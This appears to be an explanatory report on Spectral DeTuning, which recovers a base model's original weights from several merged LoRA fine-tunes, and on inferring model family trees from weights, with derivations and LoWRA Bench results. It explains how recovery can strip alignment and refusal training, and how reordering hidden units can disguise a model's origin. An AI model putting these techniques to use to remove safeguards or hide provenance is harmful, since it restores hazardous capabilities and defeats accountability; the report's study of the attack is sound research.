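# Recovering base-model weights from fine-tunes and inferring model family trees from weights

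## Fine-tuned models, low-rank updates and model trees

A neural network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Most of them sit in rectangular tables called weight matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers x as input, multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get Wx, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. Developers often start with existing weights and train them further, and the new weights tend to stay close to the old ones. Researchers have used that closeness to compute a base model's original weights from its modified descendants, and to work out which models in a group descend from which others.

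### Base models and aligned models

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no extra training to follow instructions or behave safely. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) distinguishes base models from instruction-tuned models by this lack of extra training. Any further training from existing weights is called fine-tuning, and the resulting model is a fine-tune.

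Alignment training is fine-tuning toward the behaviour the developer wants, including refusals where an answer could do harm. It usually runs in stages, collectively called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well. According to *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), it has become the central and most compute-intensive part of post-training.

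A publisher may have good reason to release only the aligned model. Models learn to refuse in the late stages of training, so the base model lacks refusals, and released weights cannot be recalled. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight language models, reports that OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material before pre-training but taught the models to refuse during post-training. OpenAI also warns that it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access once the weights are out.

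Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, wrote that publishers usually release only the aligned version, on the unspoken assumption that nobody can recover the base. This overstates how common the practice is among open models today. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, for example, draws on 14 public pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Researchers can also use such pairs to check how closely a recovered base matches the true one.

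Recovering a base model's behaviour differs from recovering its weights. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the researcher Jack Morris modified the smaller OpenAI model until it wrote much like a base model, and that he said explicitly he had not found the original weights.

### LoRA, adapters and merged weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each chosen matrix W and trains only an addition to it:

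W' = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W. The developer sets r, the rank of the update, far below d and k. B starts as all zeros, so W' equals W when training begins. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which acts roughly like a learning rate. This constant changes the size of the update but not its rank, so one can treat it as part of B.

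A weight matrix in a language model of 7 billion parameters commonly has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. At rank 64, which Horwitz and colleagues used to fine-tune the language model Mistral-7B, B and A for such a matrix hold 4,096 × 64 numbers each. The total is 524,288, or one thirty-second of the full matrix. Lower ranks reduce the number further. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues updated only two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4, and the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They had guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has few independent directions, and in their tests a rank of one or two could be enough even where the full matrix had rank 12,288.

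A developer can release the result in two forms. One is an adapter, a separate file that contains only B and A. The *PEFT documentation* from Hugging Face, the company behind the largest public repository of models, describes a 6.3-megabyte adapter for a model with 350 million parameters. The company's *Transformers documentation* notes that the adapter files saved during training do not include the base model, so anyone who wants to run an adapter must get W from somewhere else.

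Merged weights are the sum W' = W + BA, stored as a single matrix. Merging avoids an extra multiplication each time the model runs, and *BaLoRA* (2026) still describes it as the normal last step before use. The merged file does not record how much of each number came from W and how much from BA.

Anyone who also has the adapter can subtract BA from W' to get W back. Hu and colleagues mention this as a convenient way to switch a running system from one task to another. If a publisher releases a merged model and, separately, the exact adapter that went into it, anyone can therefore recover the base's original values for the adapted matrices, up to rounding. The base's other matrices were never altered, so the merged model already contains them.

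Recovering the base weights W is hard when only the merged weights W' are available, without the adapter. A single fine-tune gives one equation, W' = W + BA, which has infinitely many solutions because W, B and A are all unknown. Several fine-tunes of the same base narrow these down, since they share W and each update BA has low rank. Spectral DeTuning, the recovery algorithm of Horwitz and colleagues, uses this structure.

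### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) has rank 1 because its rows are identical, so every output is a multiple of (1, 1). The product BA has rank at most r because A has r rows and therefore reduces every input to r numbers before B is applied.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) describes any matrix as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretch factors are the singular values. The matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

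The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) sends the input (1, 1) to (4, 4), which is four times as long, and the input (1, −1) to (2, −2), which is twice as long. The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are their outputs, so the singular values are 4 and 2, and the rank is 2. To approximate this matrix with one of rank 1, we keep the stretch by 4 and drop the stretch by 2, which leaves the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). The part we dropped has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its squared entries add up to 4, the square of the dropped singular value. No other rank-1 matrix is closer to the original on that measure. For a matrix of any size, the best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest singular values with their directions and sets the rest to zero.

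Computers round weights when storing them, so singular values that should be zero are often tiny instead. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, therefore count only the singular values above a small threshold, and in practice "rank" means this count.

Subtracting one fine-tuned model's weights from another's can reveal that they share a base. Suppose two developers each fine-tune the same 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W with a rank-64 update and publish the merged weights. Each published matrix will generally have full rank, but subtracting one from the other cancels W and leaves the difference of the two updates, whose rank is at most 64 + 64 = 128. At least 3,968 of its 4,096 singular values are therefore zero apart from rounding, a pattern that two unrelated matrices would not produce by chance. A full-rank difference does not show that two models are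 unrelated, since full fine-tuning of a shared base will typically produce one as well.

### Hidden units have no fixed order

A layer's hidden units are the values it passes to the next layer. A model file lists them in an arbitrary order, which complicates comparing two models number by number.

Reordering a network's hidden units can change its stored weights without changing its output. Suppose a small network takes two inputs, p and q, computes the hidden values p and 2q, replaces any negative value with zero, and adds 3 times the first to 5 times the second. Its first matrix, W₁, has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and its second, W₂, is the single row (3, 5). Swapping the hidden units changes the rows of W₁ to (0, 2) and (1, 0), and W₂ to (5, 3). All six stored numbers change, but both versions give 13 for the input (1, 1) and agree on every other input. In general, if P is a matrix that reorders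 the hidden units, replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the output unchanged, because the transpose Pᵀ reverses the reordering. Even a layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

Two models that start from different random weights generally end up with their hidden units in different orders, so their weights are far apart entry by entry even when they learn from the same data. A fine-tune mostly keeps its parent's order. In their model-tree paper, Horwitz and colleagues cite earlier research for both points. They offer them as intuition for why distance between weights separates families, but rely mainly on experiments to support the claim. Someone who wants to disguise a model's origin can exploit this reliance on order, because reordering the hidden units changes the distance without changing how the model works.

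### The model tree

A model tree shows which models were fine-tuned from which. The base model is the root, and an arrow runs from each parent to every model fine-tuned directly from it. A parent may have many children, but every model except the root has exactly one parent.

Four real models make a small example. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) compares Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B with seven of its released descendants, among them Meta's own Instruct version and the successive stages of Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists those stages in order, SFT before DPO. Leaving out the other descendants, the tree is:

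```
Llama-3.1-8B (base model)
├── Llama-3.1-8B Instruct
└── Tülu 3 SFT
    └── Tülu 3 DPO
```

The distance between two models on the tree is the number of arrows between them, ignoring direction. Tülu SFT and Tülu DPO are one step apart. The Instruct model and Tülu SFT are siblings, so they are two steps apart, and the Instruct model and Tülu DPO are three steps apart.

Real model trees branch more than this. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three separate lines of post-training from one base for OLMo 3 7B, another Allen Institute model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 146 derivatives of an IBM base model, Granite 3.1. Of the base's eighteen direct children, only five are fine-tunes. The other thirteen are quantized copies, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory.

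On Hugging Face, the person who uploads a model can name its parent in a field called base_model. The site's *Model Cards* page lists four ways a model can be related to its parent: as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. A merge combines two or more models, so it has more than one parent and doesn't fit in a tree. Filling in the field is optional, and Horwitz and colleagues found that most public models lacked useful information about their heritage.

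### Relatedness, direction and missing weights

Disputes over a model's origin tend to conflate three questions that require different evidence: whether two models are related, which of them came first, and what the weights of an unreleased ancestor were.

If the weights of Tülu SFT and Tülu DPO are much closer together than those of independent models would be, that supports a shared ancestry. Closeness alone does not show that one is the parent of the other, since they may be siblings. It also does not show which came first, because distance is the same in both directions. Finding the order requires a quantity that consistently rises or falls during training. Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain, but they must know beforehand whether a model was in broad, general training or narrower specialisation, because kurtosis moves in opposite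 directions in the two cases.

If Meta had never released Llama-3.1-8B, a lineage test on the remaining three models might show that they are related, but the root's weights would still be unknown. Computing those weights requires low-rank updates, and a model tree does not record how its members were trained. For base-weight recovery, Horwitz and colleagues assume from the outset that all the fine-tunes come from one base model.

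An investigator's options also depend on their access to the models. White-box access means having the weights, grey-box access means seeing the probabilities that the model assigns to given text, and black-box access means seeing only its outputs, as a user of an ordinary chat service does. Base-weight recovery requires white-box access to several merged LoRA fine-tunes of the same base, but it needs no training data and the investigator never has to run the models. Rebuilding a model tree from weights requires white-box access to every model to be included and knowledge of each one's training stage. Neither method works on a model behind an API, the interface through which a company sells use of a model while keeping the weights.

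A watermark is a pattern that an owner plants in a model's weights or outputs, usually with a secret key for finding it later. The owner must insert it before release, so watermarking cannot help with a model already in circulation without one. Base-weight recovery and lineage tests need no such preparation because they use the traces that ordinary training leaves in the weights.

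## Computing the base weights from several low-rank fine-tunes

An investigator has n merged models and believes that all of them are LoRA fine-tunes of one unreleased base. For any one layer, the files hold n matrices:

W'ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, for i = 1, 2, …, n

Here W is the base model's matrix and Mᵢ is the update BA added in model i, with rank at most r. The investigator sees only the left-hand side and wants to recover W. Horwitz and colleagues posed this problem in their 2024 recovery paper. They count an attempt as successful to a precision ε if the distances between the recovered and true matrices sum to less than ε over all the fine-tuned layers. Each layer is a separate problem because the layers do not interact.

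They then restate the problem as a minimisation. Choose a candidate base W and candidate updates M₁ to Mₙ, each of rank at most r, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

‖W'₁ − (W + M₁)‖² + … + ‖W'ₙ − (W + Mₙ)‖²

The double bars mean squaring every entry and adding the results, and the whole sum is the loss. The loss is zero for the true base and updates, but also for any other base matrix whose difference from every released matrix has rank at most r. Without the rank limit, any matrix could serve as the base with zero loss, because the updates could make up the difference.

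Even a perfect algorithm can therefore fail to recover the base if more than one set of base weights gives a loss of zero. If only one set does, recovery can still fail because the algorithm may not find it.

### What averaging leaves behind

The obvious first guess is the average of the released matrices. Averaging gives

(W'₁ + … + W'ₙ)/n = W + (M₁ + … + Mₙ)/n

so the error is the mean of the updates. Horwitz and colleagues use the average as a baseline and note that it would be the right answer if the updates averaged out to zero. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning makes them do that.

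If the updates are unrelated, averaging n fine-tunes shrinks the squared error roughly in proportion to 1/n. With five fine-tunes of an image classifier, averaging cut the typical squared error about fourfold compared with using just one. At that rate, an investigator would need about a million fine-tunes to cut it a millionfold.

Averaging more models can also raise the rank of the error. For example, if W is the zero matrix, three fine-tunes might have the updates diag(2, 0, 0), diag(0, 1, 0) and diag(0, 0, 3), where diag(a, b, c) is the matrix with a, b and c along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each update has rank 1, but the error is their average, diag(2/3, 1/3, 1), which has rank 3.

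Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, proved a general version of this. They wanted to train a base model that adapts easily to new tasks. In the simplified linear setting they analysed, their training objective is nearly the same as the loss above. The main difference is that they consider only symmetric updates, of the form UUᵀ. If T such updates of rank k have no directions in common, the average differs from the base by a matrix of rank exactly kT. No later update of lower rank can correct that error, so adding more tasks makes the average a worse starting point for adaptation.

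### Two fine-tunes never determine the base

Subtracting one released matrix from another cancels the base:

D = W'₁ − W'₂ = M₁ − M₂

The investigator knows D. For any two matrices M₁ and M₂ of rank at most r with M₁ − M₂ = D, the base W'₁ − M₁ fits both models perfectly.

There is always more than one way to split D into low-rank updates. Let W be the zero matrix again, with M₁ = diag(2, 0) and M₂ = diag(0, 1), so that D = M₁ − M₂ = diag(2, −1). If we replace M₁ with the matrix whose rows are (4, 1) and (4, 1), then keeping the same D requires replacing M₂ with the matrix whose rows are (2, 1) and (4, 2). Both replacements have rank 1, since one row is a multiple of the other. Subtracting them from the released matrices gives the same base both times, with rows (−2, −1) and (−4, −1). This base is far from the true W, but its loss is exactly zero.

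A matrix of rank 2r can be written as a sum of 2r rank-1 matrices in infinitely many ways, and assigning r of them to one update and the rest to the other always gives a valid split. If the updates have no directions in common, the valid splits form a family with 2r² free parameters, which is 2 in the small example and 8,192 at rank 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two rank-64 fine-tunes therefore leave only 8,192 of the base's 16,777,216 degrees of freedom undetermined, but the error can still be large because some valid splits give a base arbitrarily far from the true one.

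### Three can be enough

Horwitz and colleagues do not prove when several fine-tunes determine the base weights uniquely. The derivation below was written for this report and uses only standard facts about rank.

The column space of a matrix is the set of all outputs it can produce, and its row space is the set of all linear combinations of its rows. The dimension of each equals the matrix's rank. Three updates are independent here if each has rank exactly r, their column spaces together span 3r dimensions, and their row spaces together also span 3r dimensions. This is possible only if the matrix has at least 3r rows and 3r columns. At rank 64, the minimum is 192 rows and 192 columns, far below the 4,096 of a typical language-model matrix.

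The derivation needs one lemma from *Sparser Abelian High Dimensional Expanders* (2024), an unrelated mathematics paper. When two matrices are added or subtracted, the rank of the result equals the sum of their ranks exactly when their column spaces share only the zero vector and their row spaces do too. The column space of the result is then the span of the two column spaces, and its row space is the span of the two row spaces.

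Suppose that another base, W + C, also fits all three models. Its updates would be M₁ − C, M₂ − C and M₃ − C, each of rank at most r. The argument shows that C must be zero.

1. Because the updates are independent, W'₁ − W'₂ = M₁ − M₂ has rank 2r. The same matrix is also the difference of M₁ − C and M₂ − C, neither of which has rank above r. Their ranks must therefore add up exactly, and so the column space of M₁ − C lies inside the column spaces of M₁ and M₂ combined.
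2. Applying the same reasoning to W'₁ − W'₃ places the column space of M₁ − C inside those of M₁ and M₃ combined. Independence means that these two combined spaces overlap only in the column space of M₁. The column space of M₁ − C therefore lies inside that of M₁, and so does the column space of C. The row spaces behave in the same way.
3. Since C lies within the row and column spaces of M₁, it has no direction in common with M₂. By the lemma, M₂ − C has rank r plus the rank of C. It can fit only if its rank is at most r, so C has rank zero, which makes it the zero matrix.

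The three diagonal updates from earlier illustrate this. W'₁ − W'₂ is diag(2, −1, 0), whose outputs can be nonzero only in the first two coordinates. W'₁ − W'₃ is diag(2, 0, −3), whose outputs can be nonzero only in the first and third. The two differences share only the first coordinate, so the first model's update must be diag(a, 0, 0) for some number a. The base is then diag(2 − a, 0, 0), and the second model's update is diag(a − 2, 1, 0). That update has rank 1 only if a = 2, which correctly gives the zero matrix as the base.

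The same proof works when the three updates have different ranks, as long as the investigator knows them. If the investigator allows each update one rank too many, any rank-1 matrix can be added to the base and subtracted from every update without raising the loss, so the base is no longer uniquely determined, even with more fine-tunes. If the limit is one rank too low, no base gives a loss of zero.

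For their symmetric updates, Block and colleagues had already proved that three or more tasks determine the base uniquely, and they gave an example in which two do not. Their proof requires that UUᵀ have no negative eigenvalues. A LoRA product BA need not have this property, so their theorem does not cover it directly. They also showed that any base with zero loss differs from the true base by a matrix of rank at most 2k, even when it is not unique. For ordinary LoRA updates, the corresponding bound is 2r, because the error C is the difference between M₁ and M₁ − C, which both have rank at most r.

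Randomly chosen subspaces of these sizes would be independent with probability one, but training does not choose directions at random, so whether real updates are independent has to be tested empirically. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed about 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and found that a few shared directions account for most of the variation among them. Because some variation lies outside those directions, the updates could still be independent in exact arithmetic. But when subspaces nearly coincide, small rounding errors in the released weights can become large errors in the computed base weights. This may be partly why Horwitz and colleagues used five to twelve fine-tunes in their main experiments rather than three.

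### A component shared by every update

The main exception arises when all the updates contain the same matrix S. Write Mᵢ = S + Nᵢ, where each Nᵢ also has rank at most r. Then

W'ᵢ = W + (S + Nᵢ) = (W + S) + Nᵢ

and the released weights fit the base W + S just as well as they fit W. Subtracting one model from another cancels S along with W, so further fine-tunes with the same shared component bring no information about where W ends and S begins.

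Suppose that the base weight matrix W is zero and the updates are diag(5, 2, 0, 0), diag(5, 0, 1, 0) and diag(5, 0, 0, 3), each of rank 2. The same three models can also be produced from the base diag(5, 0, 0, 0) with updates of rank 1. An investigator who prefers lower-rank updates will therefore choose diag(5, 0, 0, 0) instead of the true W.

This happens in practice if a publisher aligns a base model once and then makes every released fine-tune from the aligned version. S is then everything that alignment changed, and the method returns the aligned model W + S, including its refusals, instead of the original base W. This holds whether the alignment used LoRA or changed every weight, because S cancels out in the differences between releases. In the model tree, base-weight recovery finds the last common ancestor of the supplied models, which may not be the root.

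For the Mistral experiments in the recovery paper, Horwitz and colleagues made 15 supervised fine-tunes directly from Mistral-7B, each on a different random 80% of the same dialogue dataset. They then aligned each one separately with DPO, so the models' last common ancestor was Mistral-7B itself. When they wrote, they knew of no publisher that had released several versions of a foundation model aligned with LoRA.

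Those 15 training sets overlapped heavily, so the updates probably resembled one another, but resemblance alone does not create the problem. S can be mistaken for part of the base only if subtracting it leaves every update with rank at most r, and subtracting a rough average of the updates would normally leave a higher rank.

If the alignment was itself a low-rank update, other releases can make it possible to recover the original base weights. The recovered aligned model counts as one fine-tune of the original base. Two more fine-tunes made directly from that base would bring the total to three, and the uniqueness argument would apply again.

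The base also cannot be determined if the fine-tunes share only one of their two low-rank factors. Suppose that every fine-tune uses the same matrix B but a different A, so that Mᵢ = BAᵢ. For any matrix Z of the right shape, adding BZ to the base and replacing each Aᵢ with Aᵢ − Z keeps the updates low-rank and leaves the released weights unchanged. More fine-tunes of this kind therefore don't help. The same is true if the fine-tunes share A and differ in B. LoRA training normally starts A at random values, and fine-tunes that started from the same values and hardly changed them would come close to this case.

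### Spectral DeTuning

Only one base fits, but the loss depends on W and all n updates at once, and no formula directly gives the best combination. Spectral DeTuning, the algorithm of Horwitz and colleagues, relies on the fact that W and the updates are each easy to compute when the other is known.

If the base were known, the best update for model i would be the best rank-r approximation of W'ᵢ − W, which the singular value decomposition supplies. If the updates were known, the best base would be the average of the matrices W'ᵢ − Mᵢ, since an average minimises the sum of squared distances. The algorithm starts from a guess at the base and alternates between the two:

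```
W = average of all W'_i
repeat:
    for each model i:
        M_i = best rank-r approximation of (W'_i - W)
    W = average of all (W'_i - M_i)
```

A small example shows why this improves on the plain average. Suppose the true base is the zero matrix and the three updates are diag(3, 0, 0), diag(0, 3, 0) and diag(0, 0, 3). The average is diag(1, 1, 1). Subtracting it from the first model leaves diag(2, −1, −1), whose best rank-1 approximation is diag(2, 0, 0). Subtracting this approximation from the first model leaves diag(1, 0, 0). The same steps give diag(0, 1, 0) and diag(0, 0, 1) for the other two models, and the average of the three results is diag(1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first round therefore cuts the error to a third of its original size, the second cuts it to a ninth, and after twenty rounds it is below a billionth.

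The first round works less well when the updates differ in size. With updates diag(2, 0, 0), diag(0, 1, 0) and diag(0, 0, 3), the first estimate of the base is diag(2/3, 1/3, 1). Subtracting it from the second model leaves diag(−2/3, 2/3, −1). The third entry is the largest in absolute value, and it comes from the third model's update, so the first round gives the second model an update in the wrong direction. Later rounds correct the mistake in this example, but a real layer has many more directions that could be confused in this way.

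Each step minimizes the loss with everything else held fixed, so the loss never rises. But it can get stuck above zero, at a point where neither step lowers it. Block and colleagues studied such points for symmetric updates. They proved that with two tasks, no such point would trap a suitable local search, although a zero loss need not identify the base in that case. With three or more tasks, they found some traps by numerical search. Gradient descent made no progress when started from one of these traps, but in their ordinary experiments on random data it almost never ended up in one.

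An investigator can compute the loss but not the error, which requires the true base. If the loss stays well above the level of rounding, the search has stalled, the assumed rank is too low, or one of the models does not come from the same base. A loss near zero shows only that some base fits. In the Stable Diffusion experiments of Horwitz and colleagues, loss and error fell together almost perfectly, but those experiments used enough fine-tunes of a single base. With only two fine-tunes, or when the fine-tunes' updates share a component, the loss can reach zero while the error stays large.

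In each round, the algorithm performs one truncated singular value decomposition per model and layer. With 128 fine-tuned matrices per model, eight models and 1,000 rounds, that is about a million decompositions. The layers are independent, so an investigator can spread the work over many machines. Horwitz and colleagues report that a cluster of desktop graphics cards recovers Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

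### The rank scheduler

Horwitz and colleagues found that the basic algorithm could converge slowly and inaccurately when r was high. The starting point may explain this. Subtracting the average from model i leaves (n − 1)/n of its own update minus 1/n of every other model's update. With five fine-tunes, that is four fifths of its own update minus one fifth of each of the others. If a direction in the model's own update is less than a quarter as strong as the strongest direction in another model's update, it will be the weaker of the two in the difference. An algorithm that must choose 64 directions for each model from the start is therefore likely to choose some that belong to other models.

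Their remedy, the rank scheduler, first limits each update to rank 1, its strongest direction, and raises the limit when the loss stops improving. In their settings, the limit doubles after 15 steps without progress, so a rank-64 run can pass through ranks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Once half of the planned steps are over, the scheduler sets the limit to the full rank regardless of the loss. They ran 1,000 steps for Mistral. For the two image models, the text gives 300 steps, but the table of scheduler settings gives 200.

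The early rounds, which use a low rank limit, remove the strongest directions from the estimate of the base, making the weaker ones easier to distinguish. In the Stable Diffusion test, over 95% of layers reached a W-Error of −16 or better with the scheduler, compared with fewer than 40% without it. If the fine-tunes have different ranks, each gets its own scheduler, which ends at that fine-tune's rank.

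### Estimating unknown ranks

A single merged matrix gives no clue to the rank of its update, because W normally has full rank and hides it. Differences between models are more informative, since

rank(W'ᵢ − W'ⱼ) ≤ rᵢ + rⱼ

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the ranks of the two updates. If the updates have no directions in common, the two sides are equal.

Horwitz and colleagues measure the rank of every pairwise difference, then find the ranks r₁, …, rₙ with the smallest sum such that rᵢ + rⱼ is at least the measured rank for every pair and no rank is below 1. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly.

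Suppose that three fine-tunes have ranks 8, 32 and 64, and the differences between them have ranks 40, 72 and 96. Adding the ranks of the differences gives 208 and counts each fine-tune's rank twice, so the fine-tunes' ranks must total at least 104. The only solution with that total is 8, 32 and 64. Two fine-tunes would not be enough, because a single measured rank of 40 fits 20 and 20 as well as 8 and 32. With more than three fine-tunes, there are more pairs to measure than unknown ranks. One test in the recovery paper used six Stable Diffusion fine-tunes from the model-sharing site CivitAI, with ranks from 8 to 100, which gives 15 pairs for six unknown ranks.

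To allow for rounding when measuring the rank of a difference, the method sorts the singular values from largest to smallest and looks for a gap where one is many times larger than the next. The rank is the number of values before that gap. Horwitz and colleagues tested the procedure on hundreds of combinations of fine-tunes with different ranks, and it returned the correct ranks every time.

The procedure can still fail when updates overlap, because their differences then have lower rank than the formula assumes. In the earlier example with a shared component, the updates diag(5, 2, 0, 0), diag(5, 0, 1, 0) and diag(5, 0, 0, 3) have rank 2, but each pairwise difference also has rank 2, so the procedure estimates a rank of 1 for each update. Running Spectral DeTuning with rank 1 then leads to diag(5, 0, 0, 0), which is the base plus the shared component. The estimated ranks measure how far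 each model is from the last common ancestor, so they can be consistent with one another even when an earlier round of alignment separates that ancestor from the original base.

### Untouched layers and models from another base

An investigator can find the matrices that LoRA left unchanged by comparing each matrix across all n models. If a matrix is identical in every model, its values are those of the last common ancestor. Like the recovery itself, this check cannot detect changes that all the models share. If a publisher changed a layer only during a shared alignment stage, that layer will be identical in every release and look untouched.

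Pairwise ranks can also be used to find a model fine-tuned from a different base, because its difference from each of the others will normally have full rank. Horwitz and colleagues tested this by adding a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group of version 1.5 fine-tunes. The added model's difference from every other model had full rank, while the differences among the others had low rank, so the added model was easy to find and remove.

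The investigator must also remove any model fully fine-tuned from the right base, because base-weight recovery assumes that every model in the set equals one common matrix plus a low-rank update. If a collection mixes several bases, the investigator can sort the models into groups in which the difference between any two members' weights is low-rank, then run the recovery on each group that is large enough.

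## How accurate the recovery is and when it fails

Horwitz and colleagues tested Spectral DeTuning on three models whose original weights are public, so they could compare every recovered matrix with the true one. They released the test material as the LoRA Weight Recovery Attack (LoWRA) Bench. Nearly all the evidence on the method's accuracy comes from this benchmark.

### What the benchmark contains

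The three base models are ViT, a vision transformer that classifies photographs; Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator; and Mistral-7B, a language model. Mistral appears twice, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with preference training by DPO, which makes four tasks with 15 LoRA fine-tunes each.

The ViT fine-tunes, all of rank 16, are the most varied. Each was trained on a different image dataset, with subjects ranging from flowers and pets to house numbers. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers downloaded 15 adapters from CivitAI, each of which adds a subject or visual style, such as pastry or lava. They inferred from the files that the rank was 32. These adapters are the benchmark's closest match to the models people share online, but a single CivitAI user made all of them, according to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *LoWRA-Bench*. The researchers also had to merge them into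 the base model themselves.

The benchmark has 544 matrices to recover: 24 from the ViT, 264 from Stable Diffusion and 128 from each of the two Mistral tasks. The Mistral tasks have the same 128 base matrices, so 416 of the 544 are distinct.

For each test, Horwitz and colleagues drew a random subset of the 15 fine-tunes, ran the recovery and measured the error. They repeated this ten times with new draws. Their baselines were a single fine-tune, with no attempt at recovery, and the plain average of the subset.

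### Weight errors and model behaviour

W-Error is the logarithm of a squared error, so raising 10 to the power of half the W-Error gives a typical error per weight. A W-Error of −16 corresponds to a typical error of 10⁻⁸, and each drop of 2 makes the typical error ten times smaller. The last two columns of the table use this conversion.

| Task | Fine-tunes used | W-Error, one fine-tune | W-Error, average | W-Error, Spectral DeTuning | Typical error, one fine-tune | Typical error, Spectral DeTuning |
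|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

Without recovery, a fine-tune's typical error as an estimate of the base model is the size of its update. Fine-tuning moved the ViT's weights about a hundred times as far as Mistral's, so the same W-Error is a much larger fraction of Mistral's update. Dividing the size of the update by the error left after recovery gives a fairer comparison. Spectral DeTuning removed all but about one part in 470,000 of the update for the ViT, one in 280,000 for Stable Diffusion and one in 1.2 million for Mistral with DPO. The weakest result was for Mistral with supervised fine-tuning, at one part in 8,000,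 although its W-Error is slightly better than the ViT's.

The researchers also checked whether the recovered models behaved like the originals. For the ViT, they ran 5,000 photographs through both models and compared the last block's outputs using cosine distance, which is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The distance from the original was 0.1 for a single fine-tune, 0.05 for the average and about 0.000001 for the recovered model.

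For Stable Diffusion, the test compared each model's images for 100 captions with the original model's, using LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look that is zero for identical images. A single fine-tune scored 0.514, and averaging the fine-tunes barely helped, at 0.482. The recovered model scored 0.009.

The language test compared answers to 100 general prompts, with each answer cut off after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). All the models sampled with the same random seed, so a perfect copy of the base should produce the same text. The score is the logarithm of the distance between the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), so lower is better. In the supervised task, a single fine-tune and the average both scored −1.0, while the recovered model scored −9.3. In the DPO task, a single fine-tune scored −3.1 and the recovered model scored −14.7. In one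 published example, the recovered model and the original gave the same answer, word for word, to a question about why cats rub against people's legs.

None of these prompts tested refusals, so the conclusion that recovery undoes safety training is based only on the weights. If the recovered weights match the base model's closely enough, the recovered model will respond to a dangerous request as the base model would.

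The supervised Mistral results also varied widely. The text score averaged −9.3 with a standard deviation of 6.9, so some recoveries reproduced the base model's text far better than others.

### Layers that do not converge

Horwitz and colleagues chose W-Error because averaging logarithms keeps a few badly recovered matrices from dominating the score, but it also makes those matrices easy to overlook. For one set of five Stable Diffusion fine-tunes, they reported a W-Error of −17.6, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. They also reported an ordinary mean squared error of 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. Its square root is 6 × 10⁻⁵, about 40,000 times that typical error.

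A few failed matrices can account for the gap. If 263 of the 264 matrices were recovered perfectly, a typical error of 0.001 in the last one would be enough to produce that mean squared error. An error of that size is larger than the typical Stable Diffusion update, so the recovery would have achieved nothing in that matrix. Still, the images from this recovered model were close to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.014. A few bad matrices evidently do little harm, at least when the model generates images from ordinary captions.

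Even with the rank scheduler, recovery failed to reach a W-Error of −16 for 1.9% of the Stable Diffusion matrices, or about five of the 264. The scheduler also made recovery converge faster and reduced the differences between layers.

Someone who needs the exact base weights should check each layer's loss separately. If a layer's loss is well above the rest, they should rerun that layer with more rounds or more fine-tunes.

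### Higher ranks and mixed ranks

The clearest failure in the published results came when the researchers raised the rank of the ViT fine-tunes. They report two sets of runs:

| Rank | W-Error, first set | W-Error, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −15.6 | −15.8 |
| 12 | −15.6 | −15.8 |
| 16 | −13.5 | −15.3 |
| 32 | −4.8 | −9.6 |

At rank 32, the first set has a typical error of 0.004 per weight, about as large as the update of an ordinary rank-16 fine-tune, so the recovery essentially failed. The paper labels both sets "Using 5 LoRAs" in both the preprint and the conference version, so one label is probably a mistake. More fine-tunes in the second set would explain its better results, but the paper doesn't give any number other than five.

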